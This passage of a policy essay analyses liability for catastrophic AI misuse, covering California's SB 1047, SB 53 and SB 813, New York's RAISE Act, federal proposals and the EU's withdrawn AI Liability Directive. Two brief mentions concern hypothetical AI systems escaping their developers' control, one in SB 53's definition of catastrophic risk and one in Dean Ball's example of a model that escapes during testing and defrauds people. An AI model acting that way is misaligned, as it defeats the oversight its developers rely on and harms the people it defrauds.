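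The argument for this approach was that little was known about which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state agency with no experience building frontier models might have required the wrong tests, and companies would have had to run them anyway. Under Anthropic's plan, developers could change their methods as they learned. "Honest skeptics" of catastrophic risk could skip precautions they thought pointless, at their own peril.

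That risk would fall on other people too. If the skeptics are wrong in the test case, 200 people die, and a lawsuit can only transfer money afterward. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a company that expects to win on causation or couldn't pay $3 billion. If courts judged best practice by the companies' own plans, an industry that wrote weak plans would set itself a low standard. A court can find a whole industry careless, but plaintiffs would need good evidence of what it should have done.

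Several of Anthropic's other requests would have weakened the bill without adding any liability. It wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents, and protection for fewer whistleblowers. A researcher at a leading company told Lovely that colleagues who worked on safety were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Wiener liked most of the proposals but was reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement.

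Wiener eventually compromised with Anthropic, telling the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the August amendments took account of the company's concerns. The amendments removed the new regulator, narrowed the large penalty, and made the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging reasonable care. They did not extend the reporting deadline, and the attorney general could still seek an injunction before anyone was hurt. The charge that Anthropic weakened the bill is therefore fair regarding penalties, but the final text was stricter than the version the company had proposed.

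In the August 21 letter, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own version. Amodei listed one benefit as tying a developer's liability to the quality of its safety plan. He still worried about early injunctions and about auditors judging "reasonable care" before any harm occurred. He also argued that transparency alone would let companies adopt very weak plans and risk only public disapproval. He suggested harder incentives, including stronger liability for catastrophes.

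In 2025 Anthropic wrote of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That description fits the March version of SB 1047 better than the final one. Amodei had told Newsom that the amended bill left the details of a safety plan to the company.

### Claims that the bill's text contradicts

Y Combinator's founders wrote that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". No version of the bill made that a crime. The bill then required developers to sign certain statements under penalty of perjury, but as Wiener replied, an honest mistake is not perjury. Andreessen Horowitz conceded most of this in August. It objected more narrowly that officers would have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk, and that their lawyers would make them list every conceivable danger until the statements were useless. This objection was reasonable,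 and the August amendments replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one.

Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Under the June text before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, people who modified a covered model took on a developer's duties only if they fine-tuned it using more computing power than the bill's threshold. The firm said three existing models already exceeded that threshold, but companies had trained those models from scratch, and the threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered.

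The firm predicted that the bill would soon cover many startups as computers improved. But to be covered, a newly trained model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, so cheaper computing would have taken models out of the bill, and only growing budgets would have brought more in. The firm's prediction was more plausible for fine-tuning, for which the bill set no minimum cost until August.

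Wiener made mistakes of his own. He told the two firms that startups weren't covered, but a startup that spent enough on a single model would have had the same duties as Google. He also wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed, but the bill at the time still allowed a penalty for any violation.

CalChamber's September letter was less accurate than its earlier ones. It suggested that developers would be "automatically liable" for what others built, although the bill's final text required reasonable care. It also said that "critical harm" included automated phishing campaigns, but these would have counted only if they caused harm on the catastrophic scale the bill specified.

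In the spring, though, CalChamber had found a flaw in the exemption for safe models. Developers had to claim the exemption before training, when there was nothing to test. The Assembly committee gave this as one reason for proposing to drop it.

### "A developer cannot control what users do"

Opponents argued that people should answer only for harm they could have prevented, and that a developer can't prevent what strangers do with its model, so liability should rest with the person who meant to do harm. CalChamber gave the example of an engine designer who must guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car around the engine, and who must pay if somebody does, even though the engine had no defect.

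The principle is sound, but the second premise is too broad. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for signs of misuse and cut off customers. These measures will sometimes fail, but both negligence law and SB 1047 require reasonable care, not complete control. CalChamber wondered whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if some possibility of critical harm remained. It could under the bill, because the ban on release applied only to unreasonable risks.

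The developer in the test case could have installed the safeguard, so its inability to control the attacker does not excuse it. The developer can still dispute causation.

The argument is much stronger for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. If the attacker in the test case downloaded and fine-tuned the model before the attack, the developer could not have seen this happening or taken the model back.

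Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior with very little additional training. According to OpenAI, the change begins after 50 to 100 examples, which the Assembly committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. The committee cited leaked figures, possibly unreliable, that put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Yet under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a copy until someone had fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across all fine-tuning below that threshold.

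But the developer still chose to publish the weights, and the families would have to base their case on that choice. They could no longer rely on the missing safeguard, because the attacker would probably have removed it. If the original model could give instructions for the attack and the attacker only removed its refusals, the families could plausibly argue that publishing it was careless. Their case would be much weaker if the attacker had added the dangerous knowledge, as in CalChamber's example of a third party who trains a model on weapons data.

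### "Regulate uses, not models"

Supporters of this view argue that the law should regulate how AI is used, because the same model can tutor a child or help a criminal, and the danger depends on the use. Andrew Ng, who opposed SB 1047, told Goldman that he would welcome a law against non-consensual deepfake pornography. Daniel Jeffries, chief executive of the startup Kentaurus AI, wanted rules for autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and voice-cloning scams. Andreessen Horowitz said that American regulation of technology usually begins when a product reaches consumers, and credited this approach with much of the country's success.

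This works well when a legitimate business stands between the model and the victim. A hospital that uses AI to read scans knows its patients and equipment, and can test the system where it will be used. It makes more sense for a regulator to supervise the hospital than to ask the developer to foresee every medical error.

In the test case there is no such business. The attacker uses the model directly, and the attack is already a crime. Before the attack, a law that regulates only uses can influence only a person who is ready to commit mass murder. The developer can add a safeguard that protects everyone. SB 1047 applied its duty of care only to critical harms, and Wiener pointed out that other California bills dealt with deepfakes and discrimination. The legislature could regulate both developers and uses.

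A rule about uses would also miss harm from a model that nobody has sold, such as one that thieves steal from the developer.

### "Liability would crush startups and open models"

The direct version of this argument is that startups would have to pay for lawyers and audits they couldn't afford, so they would close or leave California, leaving only the largest companies. For most startups this was wrong because they would not have trained a covered model. Lovely also argued that a startup that did train one could probably afford to test it for safety, since it could spend more than $100 million on computing for that model.

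Opponents also argued that the bill would hurt small companies indirectly, a concern the $100 million threshold did not address. Many small companies build on models that larger ones give away. If Meta stopped publishing its best models for fear of liability, those companies would lose free models they couldn't replace. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, agreed with the aim of holding developers accountable but worried about public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers that train large models without the revenue of a big company.

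Opponents often criticized the shutdown requirement, which they called a "kill switch". Andreessen Horowitz argued that the requirement applied to every covered model, whether or not the developer still controlled it. The bill's June wording left some room for that reading, but it treated even an unmodified copy as a "derivative" and required developers to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled.

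The duty of care was a more serious threat to open models. A company that can't monitor or recall its model has fewer ways to be careful, and if the model is dangerous enough, the only reasonable choice might be not to publish the weights. Opponents were right that the bill would burden open models more than closed ones. That doesn't count against the bill if a model's weights would help a stranger kill 200 people, because the extra burden then reflects an extra danger. But a nervous company might also hold back weights that wouldn't give such help, even though publishing them is not careless.

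### "The harms are speculative"

CalChamber told Newsom that the bill regulated "a technology that does not yet exist" to address threats that did not appear imminent. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, thought it focused too heavily on hypothetical existential risks. This argument assumes that lawmakers should wait for evidence before they impose costs, and in 2024 no frontier model was known to have caused a catastrophe.

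Amodei replied that his company's work with biological and cybersecurity experts suggested serious misuse might be possible in one to three years. This forecast came from a company with an interest in seeming careful. In June 2026, within the period he gave, OpenAI reported that one of its models could help novices create biological threats. The report made the danger much harder to call hypothetical, though it did not show that anyone had used a model this way.

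Even in 2024, the argument was stronger against the bill's audit and safety protocol requirements than against liability. A developer pays for audits and safety protocols every year, but it pays damages only if the harm happens. A company that is sure its model can't contribute to a catastrophe should expect liability for one to cost it little beyond the expense of defending weak claims.

### "Existing law already covers them"

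Andreessen Horowitz argued that a special law for AI would add little except cost, because federal statutes already criminalize weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The statutes it cited punish attackers, but they don't compensate victims or set a standard of care for developers.

Wiener also relied on tort law, which is existing law too, telling the two firms that developers of any size could already be sued if their models contributed to harm. Andreessen Horowitz answered that tort liability for software was limited, because users sign contracts and courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when the parties have a contract. This does limit claims by customers, but it does not affect the families in the test case, who signed nothing and are suing over deaths.

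The firm argued in one letter that existing law already covered the dangers and imposed little liability on developers. Both claims can be true if "covered" means only that the attacker has committed a crime, but then nobody has shown that existing law deals with a careless developer.

The argument that existing law would cope is consistent with the claim that the harms are speculative, and together they support the modest conclusion that California did not need to act in 2024. But if no such catastrophe has happened, no court has had to decide whether a developer must pay for one, so the argument about existing law is untested.

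The claim that the harms are unreal doesn't support immunity for developers, because someone who believes it has little reason to fear liability for those harms. The claim that existing law is adequate doesn't support immunity either, because it implies keeping that law, including victims' right to sue developers.

### "This is a federal matter"

Kwon argued on OpenAI's behalf that federal agencies know far more than California's about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and that states competing with them for scarce specialists would weaken both. He also argued that separate state laws would force companies to follow conflicting rules. He pointed to voluntary commitments by AI companies, an executive order by President Biden and several bills in Congress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom on August 22 that SB 1047 was premature and would duplicate federal work.

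Kwon had a good point about expertise, at least for testing models for weapons risks, but it is weaker for liability. State courts already decide whether companies were careless with explosives and chemicals, and they hear expert witnesses when needed. Scott Wiener's office answered the security argument by naming supporters with defense backgrounds, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center.

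Wiener told Lovely that he would prefer one strong federal law but did not expect Congress to pass it. Amodei thought national security questions might in theory be best handled federally, but feared that Congress would not act in time. The bills that Kwon endorsed would have supported a federal safety institute, research and education, but as he described them, none set a rule on who pays for a catastrophe. The executive order was no substitute for a law, since a president can revoke an order at will, as President Trump did in January 2025.

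Andreessen Horowitz made the federal argument on constitutional grounds. States may not place burdens on interstate commerce that clearly exceed the local benefits, and the firm called the benefits to California "essentially nil". It cited a 2023 Supreme Court case in which a majority of the justices endorsed that kind of balancing, although the Court let the California pork law at issue stand. The firm's estimate of the benefits also depended on its other arguments, because a law that prevented even one attack like the test case would have benefited California greatly.

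## Disclosure laws and offers of immunity, from 2025

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose workable rules for frontier models. Their final report, published in June 2025, did not endorse a particular bill but recommended a policy of "trust, but verify". Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around that recommendation. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, according to CEB's *2026 Key Statutory Developments*, and companies had to make their first disclosures by January 1, 2026.

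### California's SB 53

Most of the law's duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that the framework describes how the company tests for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, protects its model weights and manages the models it uses internally. SB 53 requires companies to disclose these practices but sets no standard for them, so a company may disclose that it does little about a risk.

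When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outsiders' role in them. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter report. Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Employees who work on these risks have whistleblower protection.

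An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. The legislature dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million.

Only the attorney general can seek that penalty. Victims cannot sue under SB 53, but they keep the tort claims they already had. While the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Senator Scott Wiener's office said in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that the bill "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

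In the test case, the 200 deaths and $3 billion of damage would far exceed the law's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion. But those thresholds apply only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If the attacker directed a cyberattack himself and used the model as an assistant, the thresholds might not apply.

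If the attack did count, the developer would have broken the law by leaving out the safeguard if its published framework had promised it. If the framework never mentioned the safeguard, the developer might have complied fully, so a company can lower its risk of a violation by promising less. The published frameworks could still help the families, because their lawyers could use competitors' documents to prove that most of the industry had installed the safeguard.

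Anthropic was the only frontier developer the committee named as a supporter of the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group opposed it unless legislators changed it further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions after the last amendments. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted comparable federal or European commitments.

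SB 53 closely resembles the disclosure half of Anthropic's 2024 proposal but omits the liability for weak safety plans. Anthropic backed the bill even though Amodei had warned Newsom against relying on transparency alone. A company can sensibly support a weaker bill than it wanted, but Anthropic's support for SB 53 is not evidence that it still wanted the liability.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047 and would have required large developers to write and publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first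 violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The agreed version follows SB 53 in most respects and drops the ban on risky releases. It keeps the 72-hour deadline, sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The attorney general enforces it, and victims get no private right of action, so the families in the test case would have to rely on ordinary tort law, as in California.

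The ban on risky releases would have helped the families most. It would have set a legal standard for releases, and the families could have cited a breach as evidence of negligence. A disclosure law gives them documents but doesn't set that standard.

Andreessen Horowitz and technology trade groups fought the bill. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also criticized it in June 2025 as too broad and said he worried about its effect on smaller companies, though Anthropic took no official position at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the weaker version when Hochul signed it and said they wanted a federal law.

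### Dean Ball's exchange of certification for protection

While legislators were considering these bills, other proposals offered developers protection from lawsuits if they took steps to make their models safer. Ball (2025) argued for this most fully in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He was then a fellow at Fathom, which promotes private certification of AI, though he wrote that the views were his own.

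Under his scheme, the government would authorize private bodies to check AI companies. A frontier developer could choose one and submit to its oversight. If the body confirmed that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be immune from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Several bodies would compete, each with its own technical standards, methods and fees. Developers that did not take part would remain subject to ordinary tort law.

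The protection would not cover claims under civil rights and consumer protection statutes, and Ball thinks OpenAI should probably face tort liability if one of its models escaped during testing and began defrauding people. But he wants to block claims like those in the test case, in which an outsider uses a model to kill strangers. If a private body had certified the developer, the victims' families could sue only the attacker.

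Ball's main argument is that AI is becoming a platform on which everything else runs, like electricity or the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He argues that if AI developers had to pay for everything people did with intelligence, they would be paying for the misdeeds of a whole civilization. He imagines a world of pre-rational apes in which one finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, and sells the water to the others. He thinks nobody would hold the seller liable for everything the drinkers did afterward.

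Negligence law doesn't require that absurd result. A careless seller pays only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. The owner of the spring can't make water that is useless to murderers, but a developer can train its model to refuse to help them. Ball also acknowledges that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. His comparison therefore supports protecting companies that the government supervises closely, whereas developers could decline supervision under his proposal.

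Ball's practical objections to tort law are stronger. Few cases reach trial, so courts produce few precedents, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. A judge and jury with no knowledge of AI might set the first real safety standards, in whichever case came first. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if it had little to do with the injury.

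Ball adds that only about half of the money defendants pay in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries. This is a good argument for a compensation fund but a poor one for certification alone, because a certificate that blocks the families' claim leaves them without compensation.

### SB 813 as first drafted

In March 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney put a similar idea into his bill SB 813, replacing its original text about occupational therapists' records. The new text proposed "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", private bodies that would certify AI models and applications. The attorney general would choose these bodies for three years at a time, based on their plans for reducing risk, their expertise and their independence from the AI industry.

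The March draft, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), made certification an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury and property damage, which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything else. In the test case, the developer would defeat the families' claims by showing that its model had a certificate on the day of the attack. The only exception was for intentional misconduct, so the certificate would have protected even a reckless developer.

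The draft went well beyond Ball's proposal. It covered AI models and applications of every kind, and its protection was not limited to misuse by customers. The protection would also have applied if a certified system malfunctioned and injured its own user.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the bill as granting civil immunity, although the bill's text never used the word. The committee objected that immunity removes a company's reason to be careful and makes injured people absorb losses they did not cause. It also criticized the scheme because each certifier would audit its own independence and report the results to the attorney general, who could not modify a certifier's plan. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that only a handful of organizations, itself included, were likely to qualify as certifiers.

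In April 2025 the committee listed 21 individuals and no AI companies in support of the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, opposed it. So did the California Chamber of Commerce, even though many of its members stood to gain from the defense.

### Would certifiers compete on leniency?

The best argument for this kind of exchange is that it could put a safeguard in place before anyone dies. A competent certifier would have noticed that the developer in the test case lacked a safeguard most of its competitors had, and refused a certificate until the developer installed it. The 200 victims would probably prefer being protected to having a strong lawsuit.

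Supporters can also point out that legislators had repeatedly failed to require audits. In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reviewed two years of California bills and found that none requiring an independent audit had become law. A legislature that won't compel companies to accept an audit might persuade them by offering protection from liability. That protection would also remove the worry that a company's own research into its risks might reach a jury.

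The objection is that the developer chooses and pays the certifier. Suppose a developer thinks there is one chance in a thousand each year that it will owe $3 billion. Protection is then worth $3 million a year, before legal costs, and a certificate from a lenient body protects it as well as one from a strict body. The strict body also demands expensive safeguards and may delay a release. A cautious company might still choose the strict body to protect its reputation, but the companies that most need checking have the most to gain from a lenient one. Certifiers therefore have a reason to lower their standards to attract clients.

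Ball included safeguards against this danger, which he called a "race to the bottom", and had the government oversee the certifiers. The March draft of SB 813 let the attorney general revoke a certifier's status if it systematically ignored its own plan, lost its independence, or certified a model that went on to cause significant harm. The last provision would give certifiers a reason to be careful, but revocation would come too late to help the families in the test case, because the developer's defense depended on whether the developer had a certificate when they were injured.

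The government also has to be able to tell a rigorous certifier from a lax one. Ball argues for private bodies partly because he thinks government regulators adapt too slowly to govern frontier AI, but officials who can't write good safety tests may also struggle to recognize them. Trade groups raised a related concern when they opposed AB 1405, a companion bill on AI auditors. They called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent", with no settled procedures or rules of conduct for auditors.

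The objection is decisive against complete immunity while certification is this immature, because victims would bear the losses from a certifier's mistake and nobody outside the company might ever examine what went wrong. The objection is weaker against a rule that treats certification as evidence of care, since a jury can give a weak certificate little weight. Legislators can also require audits without offering protection from liability, as Illinois did in 2026.

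### How SB 813 lost its protection

On May 1, 2025, legislators replaced the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless it received admissible evidence to the contrary. The new version also required the attorney general to write rules on certifiers' conflicts of interest.

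The presumption would have helped developers much less than it may appear, because plaintiffs in a negligence case already have to prove that the defendant was careless. In the test case, the families could counter it with evidence that most competitors had installed the missing safeguard. The presumption also concerned only care, so it would not have been a defense to a strict liability claim. It would have helped most against plaintiffs with little evidence, and it might have made a certified company harder to settle with.

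The appropriations committee held the bill later that month. McNerney revived it in January 2026 without the presumption or any protection in its place. Later versions created a state commission to write voluntary safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge AI in hospitals, banks and power grids, and in August legislators dropped the commission.

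The Assembly passed the final version on August 30 by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate agreed with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Newsom signed it on September 9, together with AB 1405, which, according to CIO Dive, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. KION reported that he called for national regulations when he signed the bills.

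The enacted text no longer includes any immunity or presumption. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers may pay these auditors at market rates but cannot make payment depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire an auditor or undergo an audit, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability.

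Under the one remaining sentence about lawsuits, if someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit "has been performed" in accordance with a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The sentence refers only to performing an audit, not to passing one. The developer in the test case could tell the jury about its audit, and the families could reply that the auditors had failed to notice that the safeguard was missing, or had reported it and the developer had ignored them. Courts already give weight to industry standards when they judge reasonable care, so the provision probably does little more than make it harder to keep an audit out of evidence.

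CalMatters' undated list of positions includes Anthropic as a supporter of SB 813, alongside Fathom and several AI safety groups, but does not include OpenAI. No AI company was among the supporters in April 2025, so the list does not show that Anthropic backed the original immunity. By June 2026, Amodei was calling for stricter rules than SB 813's, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a power to block the release of models that failed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration, which keeps unsafe aircraft out of service. His proposal is about prevention and does not address what a developer should owe if a model passes the test but still causes deaths.

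### What companies asked the White House for

Early in 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan. Most of the large companies replied in March, and their submissions show what they wanted from a government that was likely to listen.

OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between frontier developers and the federal government. Companies that joined would work with federal experts on national security risks and in return get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Altman had not asked the Senate for any such protection in 2023, when he said that companies should have clear responsibility. The submission did not specify which claims the protection would cover, so it is unclear whether the families in the test case could still have sued.

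Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models and proposed that liability for each stage of an AI system's life should fall on whoever has the most control over that stage. Google argued that developers often can't see how a business customer uses their model, and that the customer is better placed to manage the risks. But if the attacker in the test case used the model through the developer's own service, the developer had more control than anyone except the attacker, and Google's principle would support holding the developer liable.

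Andreessen Horowitz repeated its position from the fight over SB 1047 that the federal government should take the lead on model development and the law should punish harmful uses. Meta defended open models and asked the administration to confirm that companies may train AI on copyrighted material, which is a separate legal question from liability for catastrophes. Anthropic concentrated on national security testing, export controls, laboratory security and energy. It neither asked for protection from lawsuits nor repeated its 2024 argument for stronger liability.

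The White House's July 2025 plan offered developers no general protection from liability, but it ordered a review of earlier Federal Trade Commission investigations to make sure they did not rest on legal theories that unduly burdened AI innovation.

### Senator Lummis's RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act. It offered AI developers immunity from civil suits over errors their products made when doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals used them to serve clients. The bill's rationale was that a professional who understands a tool's limits should take responsibility for relying on it.

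To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the system, and a model specification, which sets out how it wants the system to behave. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures and keep these documents current, or it would lose the protection. It could withhold trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety. No outside body would certify that it had met these conditions. The immunity would not cover recklessness, fraud or willful misconduct.

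Under the RISE Act, if a doctor prescribed a dangerous dose that an AI system had recommended, the patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice, but not a developer that had met the act's conditions. The doctor would often be insured, whereas the families in the test case could sue only the attacker if the developer were immune. However, the act would not have affected the families' claim against the developer, because a terrorist is not a licensed professional serving a client. The proposal mainly concerned everyday errors, and it shows that a safe harbor can be narrow enough to exclude catastrophic misuse.

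The conditions were weaker than Ball's or SB 813's in one respect, because a developer could qualify by disclosing a serious flaw without fixing it. This may be acceptable when a trained professional reads the warning and can refuse to use the product. Granting immunity in exchange for disclosure would make no sense for mass casualties, since the victims of an attack never see the model card.

### The AI LEAD Act

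The same Congress also received a bill to widen liability, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced on September 30, 2025, the day after Newsom signed SB 53. Senator Josh Hawley's office (2025), in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, said the act would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring products liability claims when the systems caused harm. Hawley argued that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that breaks and injures their child, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently.

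The bill would have created a federal claim against developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all have sued, and states could have kept stronger protections. The bill was close to the federal right to sue that Hawley had suggested to Altman in 2023, and to Arnold's request that Congress declare AI systems to be products.

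For the families in the test case, the main benefit would be certainty that a model counts as a product, which state courts have not settled. The developer could no longer get the case dismissed by arguing that a model is a service. Products liability generally protects bystanders as well as buyers, so it would not matter that the victims had never used the model.

The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the design was defective and that it caused the deaths. The missing safeguard would be their best evidence of a defect, but it would already support a negligence claim. Calling the model a product might therefore add less than Hawley's comparison suggests. A defect is easier to see in a toy car that breaks than in the model in the test case, which did what its user wanted.

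Both senators presented the bill as a response to chatbots that harm children and other users, and neither mentioned mass-casualty attacks when announcing it. A court applying it to such an attack would therefore have to decide how far it covers third-party misuse.

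## Europe's withdrawn liability directive

The European Union took up AI liability before the US Congress did. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. On September 28, 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed two directives. A directive sets out what each member state's law must achieve. The AI Liability Directive would have helped victims prove their claims against careless companies, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The other proposal, a revision of the 1985 Product Liability Directive, passed in 2024 and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026.

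### What the AI Liability Directive would have done

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have left each country's negligence law in place and changed only how victims proved their case. The Commission worried that because AI systems are opaque, a victim might be unable to show how a company's mistake led to a particular output.

A court would have presumed the link between a company's breach and its AI's output under three conditions. The victim would have had to show that the company had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm, it would have had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output, and the victim would have had to prove that the output caused the damage. If an AI-controlled insulin pump trained on poor data gave a patient an overdose, she would have had to prove that the data fell below the legal standard and that the overdose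 injured her, but not how the bad data had produced that dose. The company could have tried to rebut the presumption.

Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, even before a lawsuit began, if the victim had a plausible claim and the company had refused an earlier request. If a defendant disobeyed such an order during the lawsuit, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty. But EU law classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose, so a general-purpose model would not automatically have qualified. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a legislative history, records that Parliament's research service recommended in 2024 extending the proposal to general-purpose AI.

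The presumption would have done little to help the families in the test case. They can already argue that a working safeguard would have made the model refuse. Their difficulty is linking the output to the deaths, which the proposal still left victims to prove. The developer will say that the attacker could have used a rival's model. The preamble also stated that the directive did not need to cover harm from a human decision when the AI had only supplied information or advice. If the attacker asked the model for instructions and carried them out himself, the directive would probably not have helped the families. They would have had a better chance if the model had carried out a cyberattack itself.

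In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone criticized that part of the preamble for weakening the proposal. She thought courts might have avoided applying it where an AI system's advice had substantially shaped the human decision. That reasoning applies more easily to a loan officer who follows a computer's score than to a man who had already decided to kill.

Business objections helped keep the proposal modest. The European Commission's consultation drew 233 responses. Consumer groups, academics and members of the public strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, but most business respondents considered strict liability disproportionate. Businesses also objected to reversing the burden of proof, and the Commission cited their objections in explaining why it chose presumptions that defendants could rebut. It planned to reconsider strict liability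 and compulsory insurance five years after the deadline for national laws.

### The withdrawal, and what is known about the lobbying

On February 11, 2025, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It approved the withdrawal on July 16 and published it on October 6, according to the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave a further reason, that member states would have applied the rules differently, according to Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (2025).

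Virkkunen had a point, since the proposal let countries keep rules more favorable to victims, and Frattone thought some of its key terms were too vague to produce uniform law. But without the directive, companies and victims still face 27 national systems, the problem the Commission had set out to reduce.

Trade associations had asked for the withdrawal. Agence Europe's *Digital lobbies believe AI Act's "overly complex" implementation risks penalising EU* reports that eight digital lobby groups complained to the Commission on January 17 that the proposal would add a possibly unnecessary layer of regulation. On January 29, 12 associations issued the statement in MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). The signatories included the Business Software Alliance, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and the Computer & Communications Industry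 Association. They argued that the revised Product Liability Directive already covered AI and that lawmakers should see how it worked before adding anything. They also feared that the proposal would disrupt contracts in which businesses divide liability among themselves.

The argument about overlap was good for injured people, because the product directive has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. It was weaker for businesses that suffer losses and for victims of discrimination, whom the product directive does not cover. The associations also overstated their evidence. They wrote that Parliament's research service had confirmed there was no evidence of a clear legal gap, but by their own account it had said only that the Commission's impact assessment was unclear about how the proposal would interact with other laws.

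In IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, Axel Voss, the German center-right member who led Parliament's work on the proposal, says the reason for the withdrawal "likely lies in pressure from industry lobbyists". Civil society groups also protested the withdrawal in an open letter. Tiemo Wölken, a German social democrat in the Parliament, sued the Commission for documents about the decision. He pointed out that the decision followed a meeting in Paris between Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US Vice President JD Vance.

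According to the public record, the associations asked for the withdrawal and the Commission announced it 13 days after the larger group's statement. Voss's claim that the request caused the decision is an inference. The suspicion about Vance also rests on timing. He criticized European regulation at a summit that ended on the day the Commission adopted its plan. *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) reported that the Commission added the proposal to the withdrawal list in the final version of that plan.

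The proposal was in trouble anyway. EU governments had shown little interest in it from the start, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. In May 2025 Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary and urged the lead committee to propose rejecting it. That opinion came too late to influence the February announcement, but it makes the Commission's doubts about reaching an agreement more believable. The January statement doesn't show what any particular frontier developer wanted, because only associations signed it.

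### Software as a product

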